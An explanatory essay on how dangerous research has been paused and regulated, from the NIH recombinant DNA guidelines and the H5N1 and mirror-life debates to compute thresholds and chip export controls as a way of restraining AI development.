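By Fredrickson's account, the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months, but they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that he had insisted on guidelines instead of legally binding regulations partly because they would be easier to change. But the NIH had no written procedure for changing them, so every critic could dispute how it should be done.

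The committee began work on a new version in January 1977. The NIH published a draft that September and held a hearing in December. It published another draft in July 1978, then went through a second hearing under the health department's chief lawyer. British scientists avoided some of this process by writing only minimum rules and letting them develop case by case.

The revision finally issued in December 1978 included the missing procedure for changing the rules. Anyone could propose a change. The NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public, and the director made the final decision. After that, the rules changed about every three months. The main steps appear in Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, and in Talbot's account.

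| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for experiments in general; exemption for those with the lowest estimated risk |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many K-12 experiments; many scientists using K-12 had to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for work with other host organisms |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
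| April 1982 | Prior review in place of outright prohibitions |

About 80% of studies used K-12, according to Johnson, so the July 1981 vote exempted most of the field from the rules. The National Academies later put the exempt share at nearly 90%.

Members of the local biosafety committees, which each research institution had to have, requested that exemption. Since 1978 these committees had included at least two people from the surrounding community, as well as scientists who wanted less paperwork. The national committee had grown from 14 scientists to 25 voting members, at least six of them from fields such as law, ethics and public health. Fredrickson had worried that laypeople would not understand the subject, but came to think they had eased the political tension.

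In April 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed that the committee turn the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a rival plan that kept them mandatory for institutions that received NIH money. According to Distillations, the rules became voluntary in 1981, but Johnson and Talbot, who described them in the next two years, say they did not. In June 1982 the committee decided not to add a ban on making biological weapons, because it thought the Biological Weapons Convention already covered recombinant DNA.

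### Who had to obey

The NIH could stop a scientist's funding, but it had no power over anyone it did not fund. Other federal agencies soon adopted its rules for their own grants. The rules still did not bind companies, and by 1977 some were working on commercial products.

In 1977 and 1978 members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills to fill the gap. One proposed fines of up to $50,000 and prison sentences. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission, with a majority of nonscientists, to license laboratories. The bills' supporters disagreed about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones, and scientists lobbied hard against most of the proposals. Growing evidence that K-12 was safe weakened the case for overriding their objections. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill, and none of the bills reached the floor of either house. A 1980 bill that would only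 have required companies to tell the government what they were doing also failed.

Most companies nevertheless followed the guidelines. By 1983, 51 of them had registered biosafety committees with the NIH. Several asked permission to grow altered bacteria, including bacteria that made human insulin, in volumes above the NIH's 10-litre limit. The National Library of Medicine says that federal agencies compelled private laboratories to comply, but Johnson and Talbot both describe compliance as voluntary. The choice was probably not entirely free, because a company that had an accident after ignoring the national standard would have struggled to defend itself in court, and legislation was a real threat for several years. Nobody inspected companies for compliance with the NIH rules, however, so the evidence that they complied comes largely from companies that volunteered information.

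Penalties for researchers with grants depended on the case. In early 1977, the San Francisco laboratory copied the rat insulin gene with an uncertified plasmid. It then destroyed the copies and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. A Senate subcommittee questioned senior scientists from the university that November. By then the NIH had certified the original plasmid, so the breach had put nobody at much risk.

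In a more serious case in 1980, Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into the bone marrow cells of two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without the approvals he needed. The NIH found that he had broken its rules on both recombinant DNA and human subjects. He lost some of his grants and stepped down as head of his division. The sanction worked because he depended on federal money, which a scientist at a private company might not have.

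### Cambridge

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, restricted experiments when Congress could not. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council's moratorium of July 1976 passed by 5 votes to 4 and covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories. The NIH had published these classes two weeks earlier, so the council could use them to specify which experiments to stop.

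They later extended the pause, and The Economist's *One city’s concern* (1977) put the total delay at seven months. Talbot notes that none of the residents on the review board knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony and 25 hours of deliberation. Other accounts give 100 hours of testimony, probably because they combine the two.

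The board concluded unanimously in January 1977 that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council agreed unanimously in February, including Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had warned of monsters. Laboratories had to write a safety manual, train all their staff and accept oversight by a city biohazards committee.

The ordinance applied to anyone working in the city, including companies. When the council renewed its rules in 1981, Councillor Sandra Graham defended tough enforcement, saying "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves", as The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported. The rules do not seem to have driven companies away. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology firms, chose Cambridge for its American laboratory around then.

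A few other places, including Princeton, Berkeley and the states of New York and Maryland, also made the NIH rules binding. Fredrickson called the prospect of conflicting local laws one of the most serious threats of the period, but the local laws mostly copied the national guidelines, which gave nervous councils an alternative to a ban.

### Success or expensive mistake

Participants disagreed about whether all this had been worthwhile. James Watson wrote in 1977 that the affair was "hopelessly overblown", and compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters for a nuclear war that never came. Baltimore thought things would have been much worse without it. Berg privately changed his mind about the danger. In February 1978 he drafted a letter saying that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm, but he never published it.

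The safety record does not settle the matter. The National Academies quotes a scientist's estimate that between 100,000 and a million experiments were done worldwide without causing even a minor illness. Watson could have expected this because he thought the danger was negligible, and Baltimore because he thought the rules would work.

The record does limit how large the risk can have been. If each experiment had a chance *p* of causing an accident, the chance of getting through *n* experiments without one would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 100,000 experiments and a risk of 1 in 33,000, that is about 5%, so the true risk was probably lower. With a million experiments, the limit is about 1 in 330,000. This would be very reassuring if the worst outcome were a sick technician, but not if it were an epidemic, because ten million further experiments at that rate would produce about 30 accidents. The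 calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed an accident, but a few extra stomach infections among laboratory staff could easily have gone unreported.

The years after 1981 are more informative because most experiments then went ahead without the special precautions and caused no known outbreak. If ordinary work with K-12 had been seriously dangerous, relaxing the rules should have revealed the danger. Together with Rowe and Martin's results, this is good evidence that the original rules were much stricter than most of the research needed, and Watson was probably right about the size of the danger.

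He could not have known that in 1976, though, so it is fairer to judge the caution by how much it held back research and how quickly the NIH gave it up when the evidence changed. Nobody seems to have fully measured the effect on research. Fredrickson, who had every reason to play it down, called the period an "unprecedented curtailment of experimentation in biology". The rules clearly slowed the field but did not come close to stopping it. Scientists got bacteria to make a human hormone in 1977 and human insulin soon afterwards, and by 1980 the NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects.

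Much of the avoidable burden came from the two and a half years in which the NIH could not revise its rules. If it had consulted infection specialists in 1975 and written a revision procedure in 1976, it might have lowered containment requirements for K-12 by the end of 1977, with little loss of safety. Supporters can still point to better physical precautions in laboratories, a benefit that did not depend on the feared organisms being real. Grace reports that Berg and the geneticist George Church both consider these precautions one of Asilomar's most important results. Many biologists new to the field had been handling viruses with very little safety training.

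The argument about public trust is harder to judge, because there was no country with the same politics but without the Berg letter to use as a comparison. Cambridge's unanimous vote suggests that visible rules reassured people, and Congress might well have passed a harsher law if the NIH had done nothing. But Watson could reply that the public was alarmed only because scientists had warned them.

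This evidence barely covers the experiments that the NIH originally prohibited, since hardly anyone did them while the ban lasted. Those experiments have never received the blanket exemption given to work with *E. coli* K-12. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) still lists work with DNA from disease-causing microbes among the experiments that need a biosafety committee's approval before they begin.

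## Later pauses in biology, from bird flu research to mirror life

In 1974 biologists asked one another not to start certain experiments, but by the autumn of 2011 two laboratories had already finished the experiments that worried people. Both had altered H5N1 in ways that might make it more dangerous. This bird flu virus seldom infects humans but kills many of those it does infect. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Ron Fouchier led the other at Erasmus University in the Netherlands. The NIH had paid for both studies (CIDRAP, *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, 2012), and the groups had sent their papers to *Nature* and *Science*.

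The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out the experimental details. According to Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, board members feared that terrorists could use the details and that publication would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely.

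The board wanted only the methods withheld from publication. Health officials and other flu researchers had good reasons to want the details, so somebody had to decide who could see them. Gregory Breit had managed this in 1940 for a small number of American physicists, but in 2012 the candidates included laboratories and health ministries around the world. Officials promised a system for sharing the details with people who had a legitimate need, but never got one working. Withholding the methods also could not hide that the experiments had succeeded. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September, and newspapers then reported them widely as they covered the dispute.

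The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's in full, and voted 12 to 6 to release the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The Scientist reported that the NIH director, Francis Collins, announced on 20 April that he and the health secretary agreed. The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his paper abroad, and granted him one in April. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

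The request therefore delayed publication by about half a year and kept nothing secret in the end. That was a failure if the papers were dangerous, but the experts who had read them disagreed about whether they were. A third of the board voted against releasing Fouchier's methods even after he had revised the paper.

In January 2012, 39 flu scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on experiments of this kind. They extended it until January 2013 to give people time to discuss the risks, according to Yandell in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. As in 1974, only a few laboratories had to agree, and they were giving up named experiments for a limited time. But Kawaoka and Fouchier already had their main results, so the moratorium could prevent only follow-up work, and they risked less by stopping than Paul Berg had when he dropped his experiment and lost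 priority. When the scientists ended the moratorium, they said that anyone relying on US funding should keep waiting until the United States had decided its rules.

### Controlling research through public money

The government issued the first of these rules the day before the board reversed itself. Under the policy of 29 March 2012, federal agencies had to review certain research with dangerous pathogens and could require precautions. If milder measures were inadequate, they could classify the research or stop funding it, as FAS (2012) reported. In September 2014 the government added rules for universities and other institutions. These covered research with any of 15 listed pathogens, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*.

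Three weeks later, after several accidents at federal laboratories that summer, the White House went further and stopped new funding for some experiments with influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It also asked scientists already doing such work to pause, regardless of who funded it. The moratorium affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten of them continue. It ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing individual proposals before funding them.

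A funder can impose a moratorium without persuading scientists that it is wise. It can also restrict work at laboratories abroad, such as Fouchier's in Rotterdam, which got part of its money from the NIH. But scientists lose control over when the moratorium ends. The recombinant DNA pause was planned to end after about seven months, whereas the funding pause lasted more than three years.

In May 2024 the government combined the separate reviews into one policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Institutions had already prepared for it when President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research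 that makes a biological agent more harmful. On 18 June the NIH told institutions to review all their projects by the end of the month (Elliott, 2025).

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, came more than ten months late and replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, whereas the earlier policies had mostly required review. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the ban. Proposals that might fall under the ban go to a single independent board, which recommends whether the funding agency can fund them. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

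The new system was not yet fully in place in early December 2026. The policy gave agencies until mid-November to issue guidance and gives institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the reviewers are in place. The NIH is also rewriting its recombinant DNA rules, first issued in 1976. *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes to extend them to all biological hazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk research.

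The policy's effect depends heavily on who pays for the work.

| Research | What the July 2026 policy does |
|---|---|
| Federally funded | Prohibits dangerous gain-of-function research and requires review of doubtful cases |
| Privately funded, at an institution that also gets federal life sciences money | Requires the institution to look for such research and report it every year |
| At a company or institute without federal money | Encourages equivalent oversight, and warns that neglecting it may affect future eligibility |
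| At a foreign laboratory without American money | Encourages the laboratory to stop |
| Purely computational | Does not prohibit it, unless it involves a foreign person, institution or country of concern |

A company that never plans to apply for a federal grant has little to lose by ignoring all this. The NIH had the same trouble with companies in the 1970s. The 2024 policy did not directly regulate privately funded research either (Zimmer and Mueller 2024), though officials asked institutions with any federal life sciences money to oversee such work in a similar way. The 2025 order called for a strategy on research without federal funding, and officials acknowledged in the first footnote of the 2026 policy that stopping everyone in the United States would need legislation.

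Scientists on both sides of the debate over stricter rules have criticised the wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of such research, said the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (*Science*, quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

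Critics who say US restrictions on high-risk pathogen research are too broad have some evidence. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 are still suspended and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also stopped some antibody research that did not directly involve a pathogen.

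The 2026 policy defines dangerous research by its likely results, so it can cover new kinds of organism, but it leaves many scientists unsure whether it covers them. A list such as the one of 2014 avoids this problem, because a scientist can tell at once whether it includes a particular microbe. But nobody would have thought to put a mirror organism on that list, since none exists.

### The warning about mirror life

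Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, which are useful in research and may lead to longer-lasting drugs. A mirror organism would be made entirely of these opposite forms.

The idea that a mirror organism might be dangerous is at least thirty years old, but hardly anybody considered it in detail until 2024. In *Opening remarks* at a National Academies workshop, Smith (2025) quoted a 1992 letter to *Science* whose author thought would-be makers of mirror life should "consider these matters in detail before getting started".

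That December, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* and a much longer technical report. Two of them, writing for Think Global Health, say the signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. The group included specialists in immunology, ecology and biosecurity as well as synthetic biologists, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, say that most of them were sceptical of the danger at first. The warning deserves more attention because some signatories were arguing against their own research plans, though scientists who looked at the question and stayed sceptical would presumably not have signed.

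In "Confronting risks of mirror life", published in Science in 2024, a group of scientists feared that mirror bacteria could evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and many of the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could not rule out that such a bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They called the analysis "necessarily uncertain", but thought that even a bacterium that infected far fewer species and spread through fewer ecosystems could do irreversible damage.

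They judged that nobody would be able to make a mirror organism for at least a decade, and then only with large investments and major technical advances. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), written for the research institute RAND, gives a range of 10 to 30 years. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50, depending on how many of the steps turn out to be difficult, and quotes Jack Szostak, one of the Nobel laureates who signed, as asking, "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?" These ranges are educated guesses, because nobody can tell how long a step will take before working out how to do it. They are better evidence that mirror life is not imminent than that it will take until the 2040s.

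Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They said governments and institutions should not permit research aimed at creating such organisms, and funders should announce that they will not pay for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes this as a call for a moratorium, but the recommendation has no end date and is closer to a ban that new evidence could lift.

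The 2024 proposal on mirror life is stricter than the recombinant DNA pause, which scientists could end by finding adequate containment. Its signatories argued that containment would not solve the problem, because laboratories have accidents and, even if someone made a mirror bacterium that could live only in a laboratory, others could copy the method and leave out the safeguards.

### What governments and funders have done

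The response so far has mostly consisted of meetings. In 2025 scientists discussed mirror life at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar, and at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies. The National Academies' publication, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), is a record of a workshop, so it lacks the authority of a report in which a committee weighs the evidence and reaches a conclusion.

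International bodies have been more definite. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board concluded that creating mirror life "could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity", in words quoted by Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter in which biosecurity organisations describe their own work, lists several other steps from the first half of the year:

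- The World Health Organization published a short explanation of the risks and the need for governance.
- An American and a Chinese arms control organisation jointly called for national and international frameworks and said that such organisms "should never be created".
- The British government committed itself to work towards identifying and reducing the risks, including through international discussions.

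The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, where Smith works, had a part in much of this. It requested the National Academies workshop. It also supported another in Washington that October, according to Gillum and Daemmrich in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, and provides the secretariat for an international policy group that the Carnegie Endowment has convened. AMR.Solutions' *The threat of mirror bacteria* (2025) describes the fund as working towards a global agreement that the research should not proceed. This involvement is not improper, but it means that the meetings do not each separately confirm the danger. A German official committee's 2025 examination of the warning, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls independent, is more useful as a separate check.

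Funders have made the firmest commitments. Several American funders have said they will not support creating mirror life, and Britain's public research funder has issued guidance on it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal money for creating it. 虎嗅网 reported that no government had passed a law against creating mirror life by September 2026, so in most places a rich donor could still legally pay for the work, as long as the organism was not intended as a weapon.

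These promises have required little sacrifice so far. The signatories believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, so funders are refusing proposals they were unlikely to receive. Such promises are easier to make early. In 2012 the board was asking two groups to withhold part of a finished paper, whereas in 2024 there was no paper to withhold and no laboratory was close to success. The Carnegie Endowment adds that nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, while mirror bacteria seem to offer few benefits to anyone. Governments should therefore find mirror bacteria easier to give up than nuclear weapons.

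### Where to draw the line

John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, says that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. It is much harder to decide what to do about research that has other purposes but would bring mirror life closer. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds that preventing mirror life is proving difficult because scientists have not yet agreed which of this earlier work should stop.

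Suppose making a mirror organism would take six steps of two years each, and scientists publish the results of every permitted step. If a rule forbids only the last step, a laboratory that breaks the rule can start from the published work and finish in two years. If the rule forbids the last three, the laboratory needs six years, which gives others longer to notice. But the earlier steps are also the most likely to have uses in medicine, so forbidding more steps to gain more warning would also block more of the useful research.

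Nobody really knows how many steps there are. Adamala and colleagues think that more than one production pathway is plausible, so a line drawn in the right place on one might be irrelevant to another. A component that looks essential today may turn out to be replaceable, like C in the example with letters. Scientists could also forbid valuable research for twenty years and then learn that it never led towards an organism.

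Their own proposal draws the line fairly late. It would ban making a complete mirror genome, a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell, or the equivalent of either. These have few other uses, so little else would be lost. They also suggest considering monitoring purchases of some specialised ingredients. They want no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for other purposes and want most research on synthetic cells to continue.

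Their stated aim is that anyone attempting to create mirror bacteria should still face several difficult, expensive and slow steps, and that governments should review the rules regularly as science opens up new pathways. They do not claim to have found a chokepoint. Relying on several obstacles is sensible when the pathway is unknown, because some may remain even if one turns out to be avoidable. But the protection will weaken as permitted research makes each obstacle easier to overcome, even if nobody breaks a rule. A review every few years will help only if the reviewers are willing to restrict previously permitted research that people are already doing and that may be earning money.

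The American funding ban applies at an even later stage, because it names the creation of mirror organisms but no precursors. Reviewers must also look at research with the "potential" for a prohibited result, but the U.S. government defines this as a result that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. A project to make one useful component would probably pass, because nobody would expect it to produce an organism. A dozen such projects could all pass for the same reason and together bring mirror life much closer.

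Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, describes a related problem with synthetic cells, which range from chemical mixtures that cannot reproduce to systems with a genome. Existing oversight often begins when research falls into a category, such as work with a particular organism or genetic sequence, but a cell built from scratch may not fit any category until late in its development. Tucholski favours judging synthetic cells by their properties, intended use and setting. This would catch more cases, but reviewers would need to know which properties matter, and for mirror life they have only theory and experiments on separate molecules.

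### Is the danger too speculative?

Some scientists think the warning is too speculative to justify a ban now. Nobody has seen a mirror bacterium, and the argument that one would spread depends on judgements about how it would feed, survive and interact with other life. If several of those judgements must all be right, the worst outcome could be unlikely even if each judgement is reasonable. The signatories themselves say only that they cannot rule out that outcome.

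Their reply mainly compares the stakes on each side. They see limited benefits from mirror bacteria, because chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways, while the harm might be global and permanent. On that view, even a small probability of harm is enough to justify holding back. This is a strong argument against making the organism, since little would be lost by giving it up, but a weaker one against precursor research, where the benefits may be considerable and the connection to the harm is less direct.

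The uncertainty will also be unusually hard to resolve. In the 1970s the NIH could run one of the feared recombinant DNA experiments in a secure laboratory, but the signatories of 2024 rule out the equivalent test. They suggest instead studying how mirror molecules affect immune systems, which would not require creating an organism. If immune systems responded strongly to these molecules, the case for a ban would be weaker. But no such result could fully show how a living organism would behave outdoors, so a ban might last indefinitely even if mirror life were harmless. That would be a loss, though a small one if the signatories are right that mirror bacteria have little use.

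Other critics worry more about how far the ban will spread than about the ban itself. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some of the worried scientists want to ban the research and others want at least to restrict it heavily. A chemist working on mirror-image drugs may reasonably wonder whether officials will distinguish between a molecule and an organism. Adamala and colleagues reply that their recommendations explicitly exempt such chemistry, but agencies will write and apply the rules. In 2025, the NIH suspended the grants of tuberculosis researchers, whom most advocates of tighter control probably did not have in mind.

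## Computing power as the presumed chokepoint for AI

Unlike the scientists who warned about mirror life, many people who want to restrain AI think they have found a chokepoint in compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a plan for preventing superintelligence that starts with measuring and capping compute.

To build a leading model, a company runs an enormous amount of data through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During this training, specialised chips repeatedly adjust the weights until the network does its tasks well. Training takes chips, data, good algorithms and skilled staff, and developers can partly make up for less of one with more of another. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the amount of computation used to train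 leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 arithmetic operations.

Nobody knows which steps would lead to superintelligence. Scaling up today's training might be enough, automated researchers might find better methods, or it might take an approach that nobody has tried. Estimates of the compute required are uncertain even for a lesser goal, AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast for such AI originally gave a median date of around 2050. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), that may have been more than a decade too late, because she underestimated how fast software would improve.

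### Why regulators prefer chips

Data centres are harder to transfer than algorithms, which researchers can share in conversation. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and analysts can count what they sell. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes a database that covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and measures them against the H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

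Outsiders can also make a rough count of a rival's chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of a site in Inner Mongolia. They used the cooling equipment on the roofs to estimate how much power the computers could draw, then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Satellite images could not provide even a rough estimate of this kind for a laboratory's algorithms.

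The count is still far from complete, since the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Counting chips also does not show whether they are used to train a new model or answer customers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government would have to make suppliers identify their customers to know how China uses its compute.

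Several proposals that Hatz reviews treat chips much as nuclear inspectors treat fissile material. Under one of them, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", member countries would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that did not join.

### American export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has changed how strict the restrictions are several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration declined to enforce. A year later, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security judged licence applications, which made it possible to sell Nvidia's H200,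 an older but still powerful chip, to China.

In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China was also limiting the trade. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries but had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, after selling $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

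Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, put China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

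- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
- The threshold is 12 million units on the government's measure of chip performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so this equals roughly 760 of them, less than 1% of the Horinger site. Linked data centres count together.
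- Most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, because of the risk that someone will divert them.
- The bureau formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

The last change matters because anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can run it without repeating the training, and weights are much easier to move than chips.

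### Thresholds in Europe and California

Two laws use training compute to determine which AI models they cover. The European Union's AI Act has bound makers of these models since August 2025 and lets the European Commission fine them from August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations in training | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
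| Legal effect | The law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk; its maker must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Its developer must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents; one with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
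| Revision | The Commission can change the threshold and can designate models below it | A state department recommends updates every year, starting by January 2027 |

Both laws let a company that meets these duties train as large a model as it likes, although the Commission can restrict a model it finds dangerous. The thresholds determine who must follow the rules, and compute suits this purpose because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. In 1976, the NIH ranked experiments by their ingredients for a similar reason.

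### How a fixed threshold loses force

Algorithmic progress is improvement in AI methods that yields the same capability from less compute. Estimates of its speed vary widely:

- Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, looked at the falling price of running openly available models, allowed for cheaper hardware, and got about threefold a year.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).
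- Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the cheapest model to reach each level of capability. The answer was about sixtyfold with one way of weighting the levels, though the median was only sixteenfold.

Suppose that some dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today, exactly California's threshold. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it will be

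10^26 / *g*^*t*

An H100 can do about 4×10^14 useful operations a second in training, so today's run would occupy about 32,000 of them for 90 days.

| Yearly improvement | Time until the run falls to the EU's 10^25 | Operations needed after three years | H100s for a 90-day run after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 1.3×10^25 | 4,000 |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 3.7×10^24 | 1,200 |
| 10× | 1 year | 10^23 | 32 |
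| 50× | 7 months | 8×10^20 | 1, for about three weeks |

At threefold a year, the run would fall outside both laws after three years but would still need a sizeable data centre. At tenfold, a small company could do the run with a few racks of chips, and the export rule's limit of about 760 H100s would not stop it either. The result in the last row is hard to believe, which is a good reason to doubt that a fiftyfold rate could last three years.

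A fixed compute threshold covers the leading developers for longer, because they usually use more compute each year. It stops covering followers, who reach the same capability later and with less compute. This gap would be very dangerous if the capability were helping novices make biological weapons, since every additional developer adds to the risk. For superintelligence, the first developer to succeed may matter most, so a rule that covers only the leaders might be enough.

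But leading developers do not always need record training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI focused on the later stages of training with a smaller model. Epoch expected the drop in compute to be temporary.

Regulators could lower the threshold each year. Both laws set out a way to review it, which the NIH's first recombinant DNA rules lacked. But nobody knows how fast to lower it. If the right rate is threefold a year, cutting it tenfold a year would soon cover many harmless models.

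### Do the gains help people with few chips?

These estimates may exaggerate what someone with little compute could do. Epoch AI points out that tenfold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Their designs do not seem different enough to explain a gain that large. Better data probably accounts for much of it, and some of that data comes from other models.

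In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. The usual estimates count only the small model's training compute, not the large one's. Because the small model depends on the large one, a rule that prevented developers from training the large model would prevent the small one as well. But once the large model exists, anyone who can query it often enough can catch up using little compute.

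Some algorithmic improvements also work better with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Epoch discusses, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times more efficient at 3×10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a more than 20,000-fold gain. If this is right, developers who already have a great deal of compute get many of the benefits of better algorithms, and a small laboratory would gain much less.

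This is probably the best technical argument for treating compute as a chokepoint, but the evidence for it is thin. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the largest figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Epoch's author leans towards thinking a compute shortage would prevent an explosive improvement in software alone. He still gives about a 15% chance that, once AI can do AI research, software will improve 100,000-fold in a year. A government that relied only on controlling chips would face roughly that risk.

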